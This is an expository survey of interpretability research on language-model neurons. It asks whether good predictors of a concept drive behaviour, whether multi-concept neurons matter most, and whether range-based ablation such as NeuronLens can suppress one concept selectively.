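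They studied grammatical properties such as tense, number and gender, and ranked the coordinates in three ways. One ranking uses the weights of a linear classifier. Another repeatedly adds whichever coordinate most improves a classifier that assumes bell-shaped distributions. The third uses no classifier and orders the coordinates by how much their average value differs between, say, past-tense and present-tense words.

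In the probing tests, the bell-curve ranking was the best at choosing small sets of coordinates, and the difference in averages usually came behind both of the others. To test whether the model uses the chosen coordinates, the researchers shifted them towards the average for the opposite value:

$$h_i \leftarrow h_i + \alpha_i\,\big(q_i(\text{past}) - q_i(\text{present})\big)$$

Here $q_i$ is the average value of coordinate $i$ for each tense, and $\alpha_i$ is larger for coordinates that rank higher. The model's input included every word, and the model only had to reproduce it. A shift succeeded if the model produced the same word in the other form, such as "slept" for "sleeps". "Prepared" for "makes" would count as a failure, because the verb changed.

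The order of the ranking methods by performance was now different. For English tense in layer 2, the bell-curve ranking succeeded on 26% of words and needed 150 coordinates, while the difference-in-averages ranking succeeded on 38% with only 30. The difference-in-averages ranking also caused more unrelated errors, which suggests that some of its coordinates serve other properties too.

However, the comparison favours ranking by the difference in averages. The size of each shift is proportional to that difference, so this ranking selects the coordinates that the intervention moves furthest. The same problem affects the finding that shifting the lowest-ranked coordinates did nothing, because coordinates at the bottom of the difference ranking barely move. The highest-ranked coordinate also moved by eight times the gap between the two averages, which may have taken it far outside its normal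 range.

The choice of intervention mattered at least as much as the choice of ranking. Shifting the 50 best coordinates for Spanish gender in layer 2 changed only the gender in 37% of words. Setting the same 50 to zero caused errors in only 1% of words, and never changed the gender alone. In most cases, the researchers could zero about 400 of the 768 coordinates in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in the later layers, without affecting the output. Zeroing a coordinate removes one piece of evidence about gender but leaves hundreds of others, whereas a large shift adds evidence for the wrong gender. A neuron that seems irrelevant when zeroed may therefore still be able to change the output when shifted.

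### Choosing neurons by their effect on the output

Attribution methods avoid some of these problems because they take a neuron's effect into account when selecting it. Arora and colleagues used one to find the neurons behind subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. These are MLP neurons. The method has six steps:

1. Collect 300 pairs of sentence openings that differ in whether the subject is singular or plural, such as "The parents" and "The parent".
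2. For each pair, define $m$ as the score of the verb that fits the original opening minus the score of the verb that fits the other one, here "are" minus "is".
3. Record every neuron's activation $n$ on the original opening and $n'$ on the alternative.
4. Treat the model's nonlinear operations as if they were linear near the original input, and calculate how much $m$ would change for a small change in each activation.
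5. Multiply that sensitivity by the difference in activation, which gives the score $(n - n')\,\partial m/\partial n$, and average it over the pairs.
6. Keep the neurons with the highest scores, set all the others to their average activations, and test the model on 40 new pairs.

The score in step 5 combines prediction with effect, and has the same form as the score Han and colleagues used to compare tasks. In the earlier example, neuron A would score 0.2 and neuron B would score 1.5. The score is still an estimate, and the test in step 6 provides the causal evidence.

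The researchers report two measures for that test. If $m$ is 5 in the full model, 1 when every neuron has its average activation, and 4.8 when only the selected neurons work normally, then the selection's faithfulness is

$$\frac{4.8 - 1}{5 - 1} = 0.95$$

They also do the opposite, replacing the selected neurons' activations with their averages and leaving the rest alone. The same fraction, which they call completeness, should then be close to zero. This checks whether other neurons could take over, in which case the selected ones would be sufficient but not necessary.

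About 200 of the model's almost 459,000 MLP neurons were enough for nearly perfect results on both measures, averaged over four types of sentence. The method counts the same neuron at two token positions as two, so the number of distinct neurons may be smaller. The attention layers kept working normally, so the 200 neurons account for what the MLP layers contribute to agreement, but not for how the model carries information from the subject to the verb.

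About as many SAE features as neurons were needed for the same accuracy. With integrated gradients, an older attribution method that averages sensitivities over several intermediate activations, somewhat more neurons than SAE features had been needed. Much of the neurons' disadvantage in earlier work arose because the comparisons instead used the coordinates of the MLP layer's output, which have no nonlinearity of their own. Selections of those coordinates had to be about 100 times larger.

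Arora and colleagues also tested whether a single neuron could change an answer in the instruction-tuned version of the model. For 50 questions about state capitals, like the earlier one about Dallas, they rescaled the activation of neuron 8079 in layer 23, whose automatic description mentions state capitals. For most questions, this could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state, for example from Austin to Texas.

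Good descriptions of neurons didn't always predict how rescaling them would affect the model's answer. The researchers sorted 23 neurons from the Dallas question into six groups and rescaled each group. Five groups changed the top answer in the expected way. The group for the concept of a state did not, even though it included a neuron described as responding to statehood.

None of this shows that the selected neurons are monosemantic. The agreement test uses short, simple sentences, and a neuron that responds to both plural subjects and chess would pass it because none of the sentences are about chess. Each of the 200 neurons could have many other uses without changing either measure. Rescaling neuron 8079 on questions about capitals also doesn't show what the neuron does in a recipe or a legal contract.

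### Role-selective neurons and model size

Predictive neurons may matter less in larger models. Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, looked for MLP neurons that respond to a phrase's role in a sentence, such as the agent (who did something) or the time (when it happened). They trained four small transformers on Wikipedia text and found the main patterns of variation in the models' MLP activations. They then selected the neurons that contributed most to the patterns that differed between roles, up to 20 per layer.

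They then set the weights of one role's neurons to zero, trained the model to answer questions such as "Who took a walk?", and measured its score on questions about that role. For GPT-2 and Pythia, they instead trained only a small layer that reads out the answer, and set the neurons' weights to zero after training. The table shows the change in score in percentage points.

| Model | Agent neurons removed | Time neurons removed |
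|---|---|---|
| Own model, 0.4 million parameters | −2.9 | −2.4 |
| Own model, 3.2 million | −1.9 | −4.9 |
| Own model, 18.9 million | +1.9 | −2.4 |
| Own model, 56.7 million | +14.4 | −4.9 |
| GPT-2 small, 124 million | −9.4 | −0.5 |
| GPT-2 medium, 355 million | −0.8 | −3.9 |
| Pythia, 70 million | −8.3 | Not reported |
| Pythia, 160 million | −1.5 | Not reported |
| Pythia, 410 million | +0.5 | −1.2 |

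To explain the 14.4-point gain, Griffiths and Musolesi suggest that agent neurons in this model have become redundant or interfere with the task, so the model does better without them. If so, a neuron could predict a role and still make the model worse at identifying it.

The evidence for this is thin. Each result for the researchers' own models comes from a single training run, and the percentages match whole numbers of questions if the test had 104 about agents and 41 about times. If so, removing the agent neurons made the smallest model answer three fewer questions correctly and the largest 15 more. Removing the time neurons, which the paper describes as causing consistent losses across sizes, would have lowered each model's score by only one or two questions.

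The largest model also started from a suspiciously low score, answering only 5.4% of all questions correctly in this test, although a model of the same size scored about 66% in the main evaluation. Removing the neurons for manner (how something happened) raised the overall score to 10.0%, almost as much as removing the agent neurons did. A poor baseline run could explain both gains even if the agent neurons caused no interference.

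The GPT-2 and Pythia results are more reliable, because the researchers repeated the experiments five times and found that removing random neurons changed the scores by at most 0.4 points. In both families, the effect of agent neurons shrinks to about zero as the models grow. It doesn't clearly reverse, since the gain of 0.5 points in the largest Pythia model is smaller than the margin of error of 1.5. The decline might be due to backup neurons, or to 20 neurons being a smaller share of a wider layer. In GPT-2, however, time neurons had a greater effect in the larger model, so size alone doesn't determine whether a predictive neuron has an effect.

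### When hundreds of coordinates have to change together

A concept can be easy to read from individual coordinates even if the model relies on a large group of them. Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, studied the coordinates of the residual stream in four language models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They ignored the size of each value and kept only its sign. If a coordinate is positive for a fraction $p$ of the words that belong to a concept and a fraction $p'$ of all other words, its score as a detector is

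$$\tfrac12\big(1 + |p - p'|\big)$$

A coordinate that is positive for 90% of animal words and 16% of other words scores 0.87. The best single coordinate for a concept averaged about that score, while coordinates rarely scored above 0.65 for random sets of words.

The researchers then flipped the signs of the coordinates associated with a concept while the model was running. This usually lowered the scores of the concept's words by 5 to 24 points. A fall of 10 points makes a word about 22,000 times less likely compared with words whose scores stay the same. Flipping a few good detectors had no effect, and the scores fell only when the researchers flipped more than about 200 to 500 coordinates together.

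Flipping hundreds of coordinates might damage the model in general, so the researchers also flipped the coordinates for a different concept, leaving out any that the two concepts shared. This had no more effect than flipping random ones. The damage therefore seems specific to the concept, although there were exceptions. For example, flipping the country coordinates did not lower the scores of country words in the 32-billion-parameter model.

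The effect also depended on the layer. In that 64-layer model, flipping the signs after layer 48 had no effect, but flipping them after layer 60 did, although the concepts were almost equally easy to detect at both points. Nalagatla and colleagues suggest that the remaining layers rebuild the pattern from context if there are enough of them. A test in an early or middle layer could therefore miss coordinates that the model does use.

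Early signs can still carry information that the model needs, even though disrupting some of them is often harmless. In another experiment, the researchers corrupted the subject of a factual question and then restored only the original signs at a single early layer. This typically recovered almost all of the probability that the correct answer had lost.

The same study offers some evidence that weak predictors can have large effects. The researchers used the weights that produce the model's final scores to calculate which sign on each coordinate would favour a concept's words. The coordinates with the strongest influence by this measure were poor detectors, scoring only 0.55 to 0.61 on average. Pushing the models towards the favourable pattern of signs made the chosen concept appear in fluent text in 60% to 77% of trials. For example, a model pushed towards animals continued "Yesterday I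 went to the" with a trip to the zoo.

However, the researchers changed 150 to 300 values together inside each of many attention layers, rather than changing the poor detectors one by one. They chose those values because their output weights matched the pattern. The result shows that one can control a concept without using its best detectors, but not that any particular weak detector controls it.

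### Capacity, responsiveness and alignment

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, give a formula for when a change inside a model will promote a concept. Let $P$ be the total probability of the next tokens that express the concept, and let $v$ be a small change to the residual stream. The matrix $J$ converts $v$ into the resulting changes in the tokens' scores. The list $r$ has a 1 for every token that expresses the concept and a 0 for every other token. Then

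$$\Delta P \;\approx\; \underbrace{\sigma(Jv)}_{\text{capacity}} \times \underbrace{\sigma(r)}_{\text{responsiveness}} \times \underbrace{\operatorname{corr}(r,\, Jv)}_{\text{alignment}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation and both it and the correlation weight each token by its current probability. The formula follows from the way a model turns scores into probabilities. A token gains probability only if its score rises by more than the weighted average, and adding up the gains of the concept's tokens gives the covariance of $r$ and $Jv$. A covariance is the product of two standard deviations and a correlation.

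Suppose the next token is "Austin" with probability 50%, "Texas" with 30% and "the" with 20%, and that $v$ raises the score of "Austin" by 0.1 and lowers that of "Texas" by 0.1. The capacity is 0.087, the responsiveness is 0.5 and the alignment is 0.92. Their product is 0.04, so "Austin" gains about four percentage points.

Each factor can block the effect. If $v$ raises all three scores equally, the capacity is zero, because only differences between scores matter. The responsiveness is $\sqrt{P(1-P)}$, so it falls from 0.5 when the probability of "Austin" is 50% to 0.01 when it is 0.01%. If $v$ raises "Texas" instead of "Austin", the alignment is negative and the change suppresses the concept.

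Shafran and Geva study directions in the residual stream, but the formula also applies to neurons, because a small increase in a neuron's activation moves the stream along that neuron's output direction. The formula doesn't include how well the neuron predicts the concept, because that depends on the neuron's input weights.

They tested the account on 50 concepts in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each concept, they moved the stream along the difference between its averages on texts that express the concept and on neutral texts. The effect was 84% smaller in the bottom quarter of cases for capacity than in the top quarter, and 95% smaller for responsiveness. Low alignment could make the change suppress the concept. Some reduction was inevitable, since the three factors multiply to give the approximate effect. The formula is exact only for tiny changes, but it still gave useful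 predictions for changes large enough to steer a model, which is a more informative result.

Capacity was scarce. At a typical point in a text, the output was sensitive mainly to about 23 to 47 directions, around 1% of the stream's dimensions. The directions that probes learned had only 38% more capacity than random ones, while directions based on differences in averages had 90% more. This fits Antverg and Belinkov's finding that differences in averages identified more influential coordinates than probes did.

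Alignment varied with the context. In most of the models, the best directions for promoting the same concept in two different texts had a cosine similarity below 0.2, even in the later layers. The position of the change also mattered. In the prompt "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is", adding a direction for "green" at the word "green" had an estimated effect on the final answer 3.2 times larger than adding one at the last token. The last token had more capacity, but its alignment was only 0.14, compared with 0.88 at "green". A neuron's effect in one sentence may therefore be a poor predictor of its effect in another.

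A direction can both predict a concept and influence the model's output. When Shafran and Geva trained probes restricted to high-capacity directions, the probes' typical accuracy at detecting concepts fell from 93.8% to 90.4%, but their performance at steering the model improved by 17% to 118%, depending on the model. Much of the predictive information must therefore also be available in directions that affect the output. Ordinary probes miss some of that influence because their training doesn't reward it.

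### When a good predictor is a good guess

A neuron is a reasonable candidate for driving the behaviour linked to a concept if it still predicts the concept in pairs of texts that differ only in that concept. As in the earlier test with cats and dogs, these pairs rule out neurons that only respond to something correlated with the concept, such as the style of pet forums.

The neuron that best predicts a concept is more likely to drive the related behaviour in a small model, which probably has fewer backup neurons. In GPT-2 and Pythia, agent neurons had their largest effects in the smallest models, and the neurons for French and for word senses described earlier also mattered more in small models. In a model with many billions of parameters, the single best predictor is a poor guess at what drives the behaviour, and a group of good predictors is a better guess.

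Changing a neuron is also more likely to have the expected effect if the neuron is close to the output and its output weights favour the relevant words. Fewer later layers can then undo the change, and the weights let researchers predict the direction of the effect. Researchers still need to check that direction, because neurons in the last layers often weaken what they detect. The concept's words must also be plausible in the context. Even a neuron that strongly promotes "barks" will have little visible effect in the middle of a tax form, where the word is very unlikely to come next.

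Researchers rarely need to guess which neurons drive a behaviour, because the attribution method described above scores every neuron for a given prompt with a single backward pass. They can then alter the highest-scoring neurons and compare the effect with that of altering random neurons from the same layers. If removing the best predictor changes nothing, they should try removing the top predictors together, and also shifting those neurons' activations towards their values for a different concept, before concluding that the model doesn't use them.

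## Does a minority of multi-concept neurons do most of the work?

If the best predictors of a concept often have little effect on the output, something else must drive the behaviour. One candidate is a small group of neurons that respond to many concepts. To state this minority hypothesis exactly, let $m_i$ be the number of concepts that neuron $i$ responds to, and let $S$ be the few per cent of neurons with the largest $m_i$. Write $D_c(A)$ for how much worse the model's output on concept $c$ becomes after ablating a set of neurons $A$. The hypothesis is that, for most concepts,

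$$\frac{D_c(S)}{D_c(\text{all neurons})} > \frac12$$

Ablating the same number of equally active neurons that respond to few concepts should do much less damage than ablating the multi-concept neurons. Otherwise, the result would only mean that active neurons matter.

None of the studies below tests the whole question. Some count how many languages or features a unit serves. Others find a tiny set of units that the model can't work without, but don't count how many concepts those units respond to.

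### Neurons that are active in every language

The main early evidence comes from Wang, Haddow and colleagues (2024), in *Sharing Matters*. They gave models the same questions in up to ten languages and recorded every MLP neuron just after the nonlinearity, at the last token of the prompt. For each question, they sorted the neurons into four classes:

- All-shared neurons have a positive activation in every language.
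- Partly shared neurons have one in several languages but not all.
- Specific neurons have one in a single language.
- Inactive neurons have none.

They then set the neurons in each class to zero and measured accuracy on XNLI, a test in which the model decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The table shows their results averaged over nine languages.

| Neurons set to zero | Share of neurons, BLOOMZ-7B | Accuracy | Share of neurons, Llama 2 7B Chat | Accuracy |
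|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 46.7% | 0% | 48.0% |
| All-shared | 9.9% | 9.3% | 22.4% | 5.2% |
| Partly shared | 10.3% | 46.2% | 17.5% | 48.9% |
| Specific | 3.1% | 46.4% | 4.8% | 48.0% |
| Inactive | 76.7% | 31.4% | 55.4% | 13.2% |
| Random | 25% | 46.1% | 25% | 40.8% |
| Random, larger set | 75% | 32.3% | 55% | 27.0% |

In BLOOMZ, a tenth of the neurons seems to account for nearly all of the model's accuracy, while zeroing random sets more than twice as large barely changes it. This is weaker support for the minority hypothesis than it looks, because the comparison between classes is uneven. A neuron classed as specific is active in only one language, so in a German test roughly nine-tenths of the specific neurons are already inactive, and zeroing them changes little by definition.

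All-shared neurons are a minority of all neurons but a majority of the active ones. If a partly shared neuron is active in half of the languages on average, about 15% of BLOOMZ's neurons are active for any one version of a question, and nearly two-thirds of those are all-shared. Removing a random quarter of the layer is a weak control because it removes only a quarter of the active neurons. Removing a random 75% is a better control because it removes more active neurons than removing the all-shared set does. Accuracy was still 32.3% with the random 75% removed, compared with 9.3% with the all-shared neurons removed. All-shared neurons therefore seem to matter more than their number explains, perhaps because a neuron that stays above zero in every translation tends to be strongly active. A control set with equally strong activations would test that.

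The drop is also suspiciously large. Guessing among three answers would score about 33%, so a model that scores 9% has probably stopped choosing from the three permitted answers. The model may need the all-shared neurons to produce an answer in the right form, whatever the question is about.

A second task gave similar results, but those from the random controls were odd. The model read a new, false fact in English and then answered a question about it in another language. Zeroing the all-shared neurons lowered BLOOMZ's average accuracy from 45.6% to 4.4%. But zeroing a random 5% of neurons lowered it by 12 points, and zeroing 25% lowered it by less than one point more. In Russian, zeroing the smallest random set lowered accuracy from 30.6% to 0.8%. Something other than the number of neurons probably differed between these runs.

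The inactive neurons also mattered in Llama, where zeroing them did more harm than zeroing an equally large random set. Llama's nonlinearity, unlike ReLU, turns negative inputs into small negative numbers instead of zero, and hundreds of thousands of these small contributions can add up.

A neuron shared between languages may still respond to only one concept. Wang and colleagues also found that the proportions of the four classes varied between tasks. Almost no neuron kept its class across every question in a task, so the all-shared neurons aren't a fixed group. But that criterion is very strict. One task has 348 questions, and a neuron with a 99% chance of keeping its class on each would keep it on all of them only 3% of the time.

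### Later work on shared language neurons

*The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language* compared shared and exclusive neurons across 20 models and six languages. It defines a neuron as any row or column of a weight matrix. A neuron counts as related to a language if removing it changes the model's final vector by more than a set amount. In early models such as LLaMA 1 and Qwen1.5, removing shared neurons raised perplexity about as much per neuron as removing exclusive ones. In Qwen2.5, the increase was often several orders of magnitude larger for shared neurons. Removing the same number of random neurons had almost no effect in any of these models.

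The method used to select neurons explains some of this difference. Suppose the cut-off is a change of 1 in the output. A neuron whose removal changes the output by 10 in every language counts as shared. One whose removal changes it by between 0.8 and 1.2, depending on the language, passes in some languages and fails in others. The neurons with the largest effects therefore end up in the shared group, even if both groups do the same kind of work. The formula for "exclusive" neurons also leaves out only those that pass in all six languages, so a neuron that passes in five still counts as exclusive. Neither problem explains the more interesting result, which is that the gap is so much wider in newer models.

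A neuron can be active in several languages without being important to all of them. Zhang, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Alignment Enhance LLMs' Multilingual Capabilities?*, studied MLP neurons in models trained to solve maths problems in ten languages. They separated neurons that are often active in only one language from those that are often active in several. Removing both groups for one language reduced performance in that language more than removing the first group alone, as expected when more neurons are removed, but had little effect on the other languages.

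The neurons that one language shares with others seem to be spread fairly evenly across those other languages. For example, if French has 900 such neurons and shares 100 with each of nine other languages, removing all 900 takes away everything that French shares but only a small part of what Spanish uses. The damage that removing a set of shared neurons does to other concepts therefore depends on whether the neurons all serve the same other concepts, as well as on how many concepts each one serves.

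Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, zeroed individual weights instead of neurons. They scored each weight by its value times its gradient during further training in each language, then zeroed the top 1% that mattered across languages. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's perplexity from 6.75 to about 3.8 million. Zeroing the weights specific to one language left the model working, and mainly weakened its ability to predict the brain activity of native speakers of that language as they listened to a story.

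A perplexity of 3.8 million is worse than guessing. A model that gave every token in Qwen's vocabulary the same probability would have a perplexity of about 150,000. The damaged model gives high probability to wrong tokens, so the lesion did more than remove those weights' contribution. It also put the rest of the model in a state it wasn't trained to handle. The collapse shows that the weights are necessary, but it is a poor measure of how much they normally contribute.

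### Units that carry hundreds of features

Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Signal in the Noise*, come closer to the hypothesis because they count what each unit carries. They used sparse autoencoders with 32,768 features for two small models, Pythia-70M and GPT-2 small. The count has four steps:

1. A language model describes each feature from the text that activates it.
2. A clustering algorithm merges features with similar descriptions, so that ten features for dog breeds don't count as ten concepts.
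3. Each cluster is linked to the units with which its direction is most strongly aligned, if the strength of the link exceeds 0.2.
4. The number of linked clusters is the unit's degree of polysemanticity.

Of the units with at least one strong link, more than a third had only one or two such links, while a few "super-neurons" had over 500. These units are coordinates of the autoencoders' input vectors, such as the residual stream, not neurons in an MLP's hidden layer.

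The researchers then multiplied each unit's activation by a number between 0 and 20 and measured how far the predicted next tokens moved towards the meanings of the linked clusters. Units with more links generally moved the output further. Amplifying the super-neurons had by far the largest effects, but masking them (multiplying by zero) had less effect than masking units with fewer links.

Masking tests the minority hypothesis better than amplification does, because it measures what the model loses without the unit. Amplification measures how strongly the model responds to activation values that may never normally occur. It is also a much bigger change, since multiplying an activation of 1 by 20 adds 19, while masking it subtracts only 1. The evidence therefore suggests that the model is highly sensitive to changes in the most polysemantic units, but not that these units drive most of its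 behaviour.

The super-neurons may be among the residual-stream coordinates described in the first section, which take extreme values, apparently because of the training algorithm. A direction of length one in Pythia-70M has 512 coordinates, typically about 0.04 in magnitude, so if the features had random directions, most coordinates would have no link as strong as 0.2. More than 500 links can't be a coincidence. But an autoencoder has to reproduce the extreme values, so many of its features could involve such a coordinate whether or not it responds to their concepts. Multiplication would also change these coordinates most, because their values are large. Comparing units with similar typical values but different numbers of links would help show whether the super-neurons respond to many concepts or just take large values.

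Pairs of features, rather than super-neurons, transferred between models. The researchers looked for features with unrelated descriptions whose directions overlap in both small models, such as one for New Guinea and one for file formats. They then tried to use text associated with one feature to influence how likely larger models were to produce words associated with the other. For place names, this succeeded in 20.8% of trials in Llama 3.1 8B and 28.2% in the 70-billion-parameter version, compared with 18.2% and 24.5% for random text. For colours, it did no better than random text in any of the three larger models.

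In a slide for their 2026 conference presentation, Gong and colleagues state that superposition "is NOT random". The results support the weaker claim that some overlaps recur across models more than accidents of initialisation would predict, with modest effects on the output. To test whether overlap follows human categories, two language models reviewed about 459,000 overlapping pairs, and at least one identified a plausible connection in only 27.7%. The transfer experiments give no evidence that a unit with hundreds of features in one model has a counterpart in another.

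### A few units the model can't do without

Much smaller sets of units can disable a whole model. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, added random noise to a short passage 100 times and ranked every unit by how much its activation changed on average. They then zeroed the units in that order until perplexity had risen at least tenfold. In Gemma 7B, zeroing three units raised perplexity from 10 to about $6 \times 10^{21}$.

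With one critical unit removed, a 70-billion-parameter model gave "Paris" a probability of 74% as the capital of France. That fell to 46% with two units removed and 0.0005% with all three. Adding up the damage from removing each unit separately would therefore have badly underestimated the damage from removing them together.

These units tend to be outputs of an MLP layer's last matrix, so they are coordinates of what the layer writes to the residual stream. Qin and colleagues chose them for their sensitivity to noise and did not count how many concepts each one responds to. A unit that the model needs for every sentence may hold a single quantity, such as one that keeps later layers' inputs at a normal size. The model would need such a unit to process text about dogs or tax law, even though the unit responds to neither topic.

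Sawmya, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Wasserstein Distances, Neuronal Entanglement, and Sparsity*, do connect importance to polysemanticity, but through an indirect measure. For each neuron, they recorded the dot product of its weights with many inputs, rescaled these values to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and measured how far their distribution was from a bell curve:

$$W = \int_0^1 \big|F^{-1}(z) - \Phi^{-1}(z)\big|\,dz$$

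$F^{-1}(z)$ is the value below which a fraction $z$ of the neuron's outputs fall, and $\Phi^{-1}(z)$ is the corresponding value for the bell curve. They call neurons with a large $W$ entangled because these neurons also tend to give very different outputs for similar inputs. They argue that a neuron that handles many overlapping features has to tell similar inputs apart.

In Llama 3 8B, setting most of the weights of the 3% most entangled neurons to zero harmed the model more than doing the same to random neurons or to the neurons with the largest average outputs, the most variable outputs, or the largest weights. These controls make it unlikely that the result comes only from large activations.

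But $W$ doesn't count concepts, and it could even be higher for a neuron that serves one concept than for a neuron that serves many. A neuron that is on for one concept, present in 5% of inputs, and off otherwise would have a $W$ of about 0.8, higher than the 0.52 of the paper's example of an entangled neuron. A neuron that adds up a hundred independent features would have a lower $W$, because sums of many independent quantities tend towards a bell curve. A large $W$ is therefore weak evidence that a neuron serves many concepts.

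### Total damage and concept-specific damage

Even if researchers counted each neuron's concepts correctly, measuring the damage from removing neurons would still be a problem. Suppose they test a model on dogs and nine unrelated concepts. They remove neurons that respond to all ten concepts, restore them, and then remove the same number of neurons that respond selectively to dogs.

| Neurons removed | Accuracy lost on dogs | Average loss on the other nine | Difference |
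|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 12 points | 11 points | 1 point |
| Selective | 4 points | 0 points | 4 points |

If removing every neuron would lower the score on dogs by 20 points, the shared set accounts for 12 of those points (60%) and the selective set for 4 (20%). The shared set therefore passes the test at the start of this section. But removing it lowers the score on every subject by 11 points, so only 1 of the 12 is specific to dogs. The selective neurons matter more to the concept of dogs, even though removing the shared ones does more damage overall. Reporting only the first column would suggest that the shared neurons drive the model's behaviour towards dogs, when they might only help it produce a readable answer.

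Most of the evidence for an important minority of neurons comes from measures of overall performance. Wang and colleagues report accuracy on whole tasks, and Qin's team mainly reports perplexity on general text. Neither group measured whether one concept was affected more than another.

One way to separate the two kinds of damage is to compare sets of neurons that cause equal overall damage when altered. In *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax*, Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) did this with the most entangled 1% of neurons in each layer of three models with seven or eight billion parameters. They set only the negative inputs to these neurons' nonlinearities to zero. For comparison, they did the same to the least entangled neurons, adding more until perplexity had risen by about as much. This took roughly 20% of the neurons in Qwen3 8B, 35% to 40% in Llama 3.1 8B and 50% in Mistral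 7B.

Although the overall damage was similar, the two changes harmed different abilities. Altering the entangled 1% made the models much worse at choosing the grammatical sentence from pairs that differed only slightly, while altering the larger set left this ability largely intact. On eight tests of other abilities, such as science questions and common sense, altering the larger set did more harm. It raised Llama's error rate by an average of about 11 percentage points, compared with about 4 for the entangled neurons. The only exception was a test of truthfulness.

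The extra errors from altering the entangled neurons fell mostly on punctuation and on words such as "the" and auxiliary verbs. Nouns and main verbs were not affected in this way. These neurons seem to specialise in grammar, and they look important in any general measure because every sentence needs it. One set of neurons is also at least 20 times larger than the other, so part of the contrast could be between concentrated and widespread damage. Even so, a large rise in perplexity does not necessarily mean that a neuron has a general role.

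The rare neurons that distinguish the senses of a word, described earlier, resemble the second row of the invented example. In GPT-2, removing them mainly affected the sense they respond to, while removing the same number of neurons that respond to both senses had little effect on either. This suggests that being shared is not enough to make a neuron important. The comparison is limited, because responding to two senses of one word is very different from responding to hundreds of concepts.

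Those selective neurons don't drive most of the model's behaviour either. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* reports that removing about 50 of them from a layer changed the next-token probabilities by a KL divergence of only 0.0001 to 0.001. The upper figure is roughly equivalent to moving a word's probability from 50% to 52%. The effect is large only compared with that of removing other groups of 50 neurons.

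The minority hypothesis is therefore unproven, and I would bet against its strongest form.

Han and colleagues selected neurons for their effect on one task, and disrupting those neurons did ten times more damage within that task's domain than outside it. This is evidence against the strong form of the claim, in which the same few neurons drive behaviour for most concepts. A weaker version remains plausible, in which a small shared core keeps the model working at all and more selective neurons determine what it writes about a particular concept.

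## Can one concept be suppressed in a shared neuron without disturbing the others?

Setting a shared neuron to zero removes its contribution to every concept it helps represent. *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning* (2026) gives an example from Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator. Switching off 23 neurons linked to Van Gogh helped remove the painter's style but also worsened images of unrelated subjects. Switching off 14 neurons linked to dogs did not stop the model from generating dogs.

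A more careful approach is to suppress a unit only when its activation is typical of the target concept. This is easiest when two concepts activate the unit with opposite signs. *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations* (2025) describes a small autoencoder for colours in which red and cyan seem to lie at opposite ends of one dimension. Deleting that dimension's weights damaged both colours, while suppressing activations that pointed towards red mostly affected red.

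### One unit, several ranges

*Neurons Speak in Ranges* applies a similar idea to language models, with a method called NeuronLens. It uses "neuron" to mean a coordinate of the hidden state, not a unit of an MLP layer. The concepts are labels from standard classification tests, such as four news topics, six emotions or 14 categories of encyclopaedia article. The BERT and GPT-2 models had been fine-tuned on these labels. Llama 3.2 3B had not, so its prompts included a few labelled examples.

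For each concept, the researchers took the 30% of GPT-2's coordinates with the largest average activations, ignoring sign. The sets for positive and negative film reviews overlapped by more than 60%, which is 2 to 3.5 times the chance level given earlier (30% or 18%, depending on how one measures overlap). Some of this overlap probably comes from coordinates that are large for any text.

Two concepts can share a coordinate and still produce different activations on it. The researchers found that a coordinate's activations for one concept roughly follow a bell curve, and that the curves for different concepts often have different averages. NeuronLens therefore assigns each concept $c$ a range on each coordinate:

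$$[\,\mu_c - \tau\sigma_c,\ \ \mu_c + \tau\sigma_c\,]$$

Here $\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c$ are the mean and standard deviation of the coordinate's activations on texts about $c$. The researchers set $\tau$ to 2.5, so the range covers about 99% of a normal distribution.

Suppose a coordinate averages 2 on sports articles and 5 on business articles, with a standard deviation of 0.4 for both. The ranges are 1 to 3 for sports and 4 to 6 for business. To remove sports, NeuronLens sets the coordinate to zero whenever its activation is between 1 and 3, which leaves nearly all business articles unchanged.

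If the business average were 2.8 instead of 5, the two averages would still differ, but 69% of business activations would fall in the range for sport. The table shows how far apart the averages have to be when both concepts have the same standard deviation.

| Distance between averages, in standard deviations | Share of the other concept's activations inside the range |
|---|---|
| 1 | 93% |
| 2 | 69% |
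| 3 | 31% |
| 4 | 7% |
| 5 | 0.6% |

The overlap between concepts is limited mainly in the fine-tuned models, although the researchers describe it as limited in general. In BERT, 86% of comparisons between two encyclopaedia categories had an overlap below a quarter, compared with 27% in Llama. For emotions in Llama, only 4% of comparisons had an overlap below a quarter, and 42% had an overlap above three-quarters.

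### Zeroing a range instead of a whole coordinate

To test the method, the researchers selected the coordinates with the largest average activations for one class, taking the top half in GPT-2 and the top 30% in Llama. They set these coordinates to zero, either always or only when their values fell within the class's range. The table shows the accuracy lost, in percentage points.

| Model and concepts | Target class, always zero | Target class, range only | Other classes, always zero | Other classes, range only |
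|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, news topics | 87.1 | 84.9 | 15.5 | 6.3 |
| GPT-2, emotions | 73.5 | 73.7 | 10.3 | 4.4 |
| GPT-2, encyclopaedia | 81.0 | 78.2 | 15.4 | 1.5 |
| Llama, news topics | 93.4 | 93.5 | 66.0 | 48.4 |
| Llama, emotions | 79.5 | 79.7 | 69.6 | 59.4 |
| Llama, encyclopaedia | 99.2 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 66.3 |

Using ranges removed the target almost as well and always did less damage to the other classes. The largest improvements were 25 points in Llama and 14 in GPT-2. (The paper's introduction gives the 14-point figure for Llama, but the results give it for GPT-2.) Even with the 25-point improvement, Llama lost 66 points on the classes it was supposed to keep. GPT-2 was the only model in which the method came close to removing one concept without disturbing the others.

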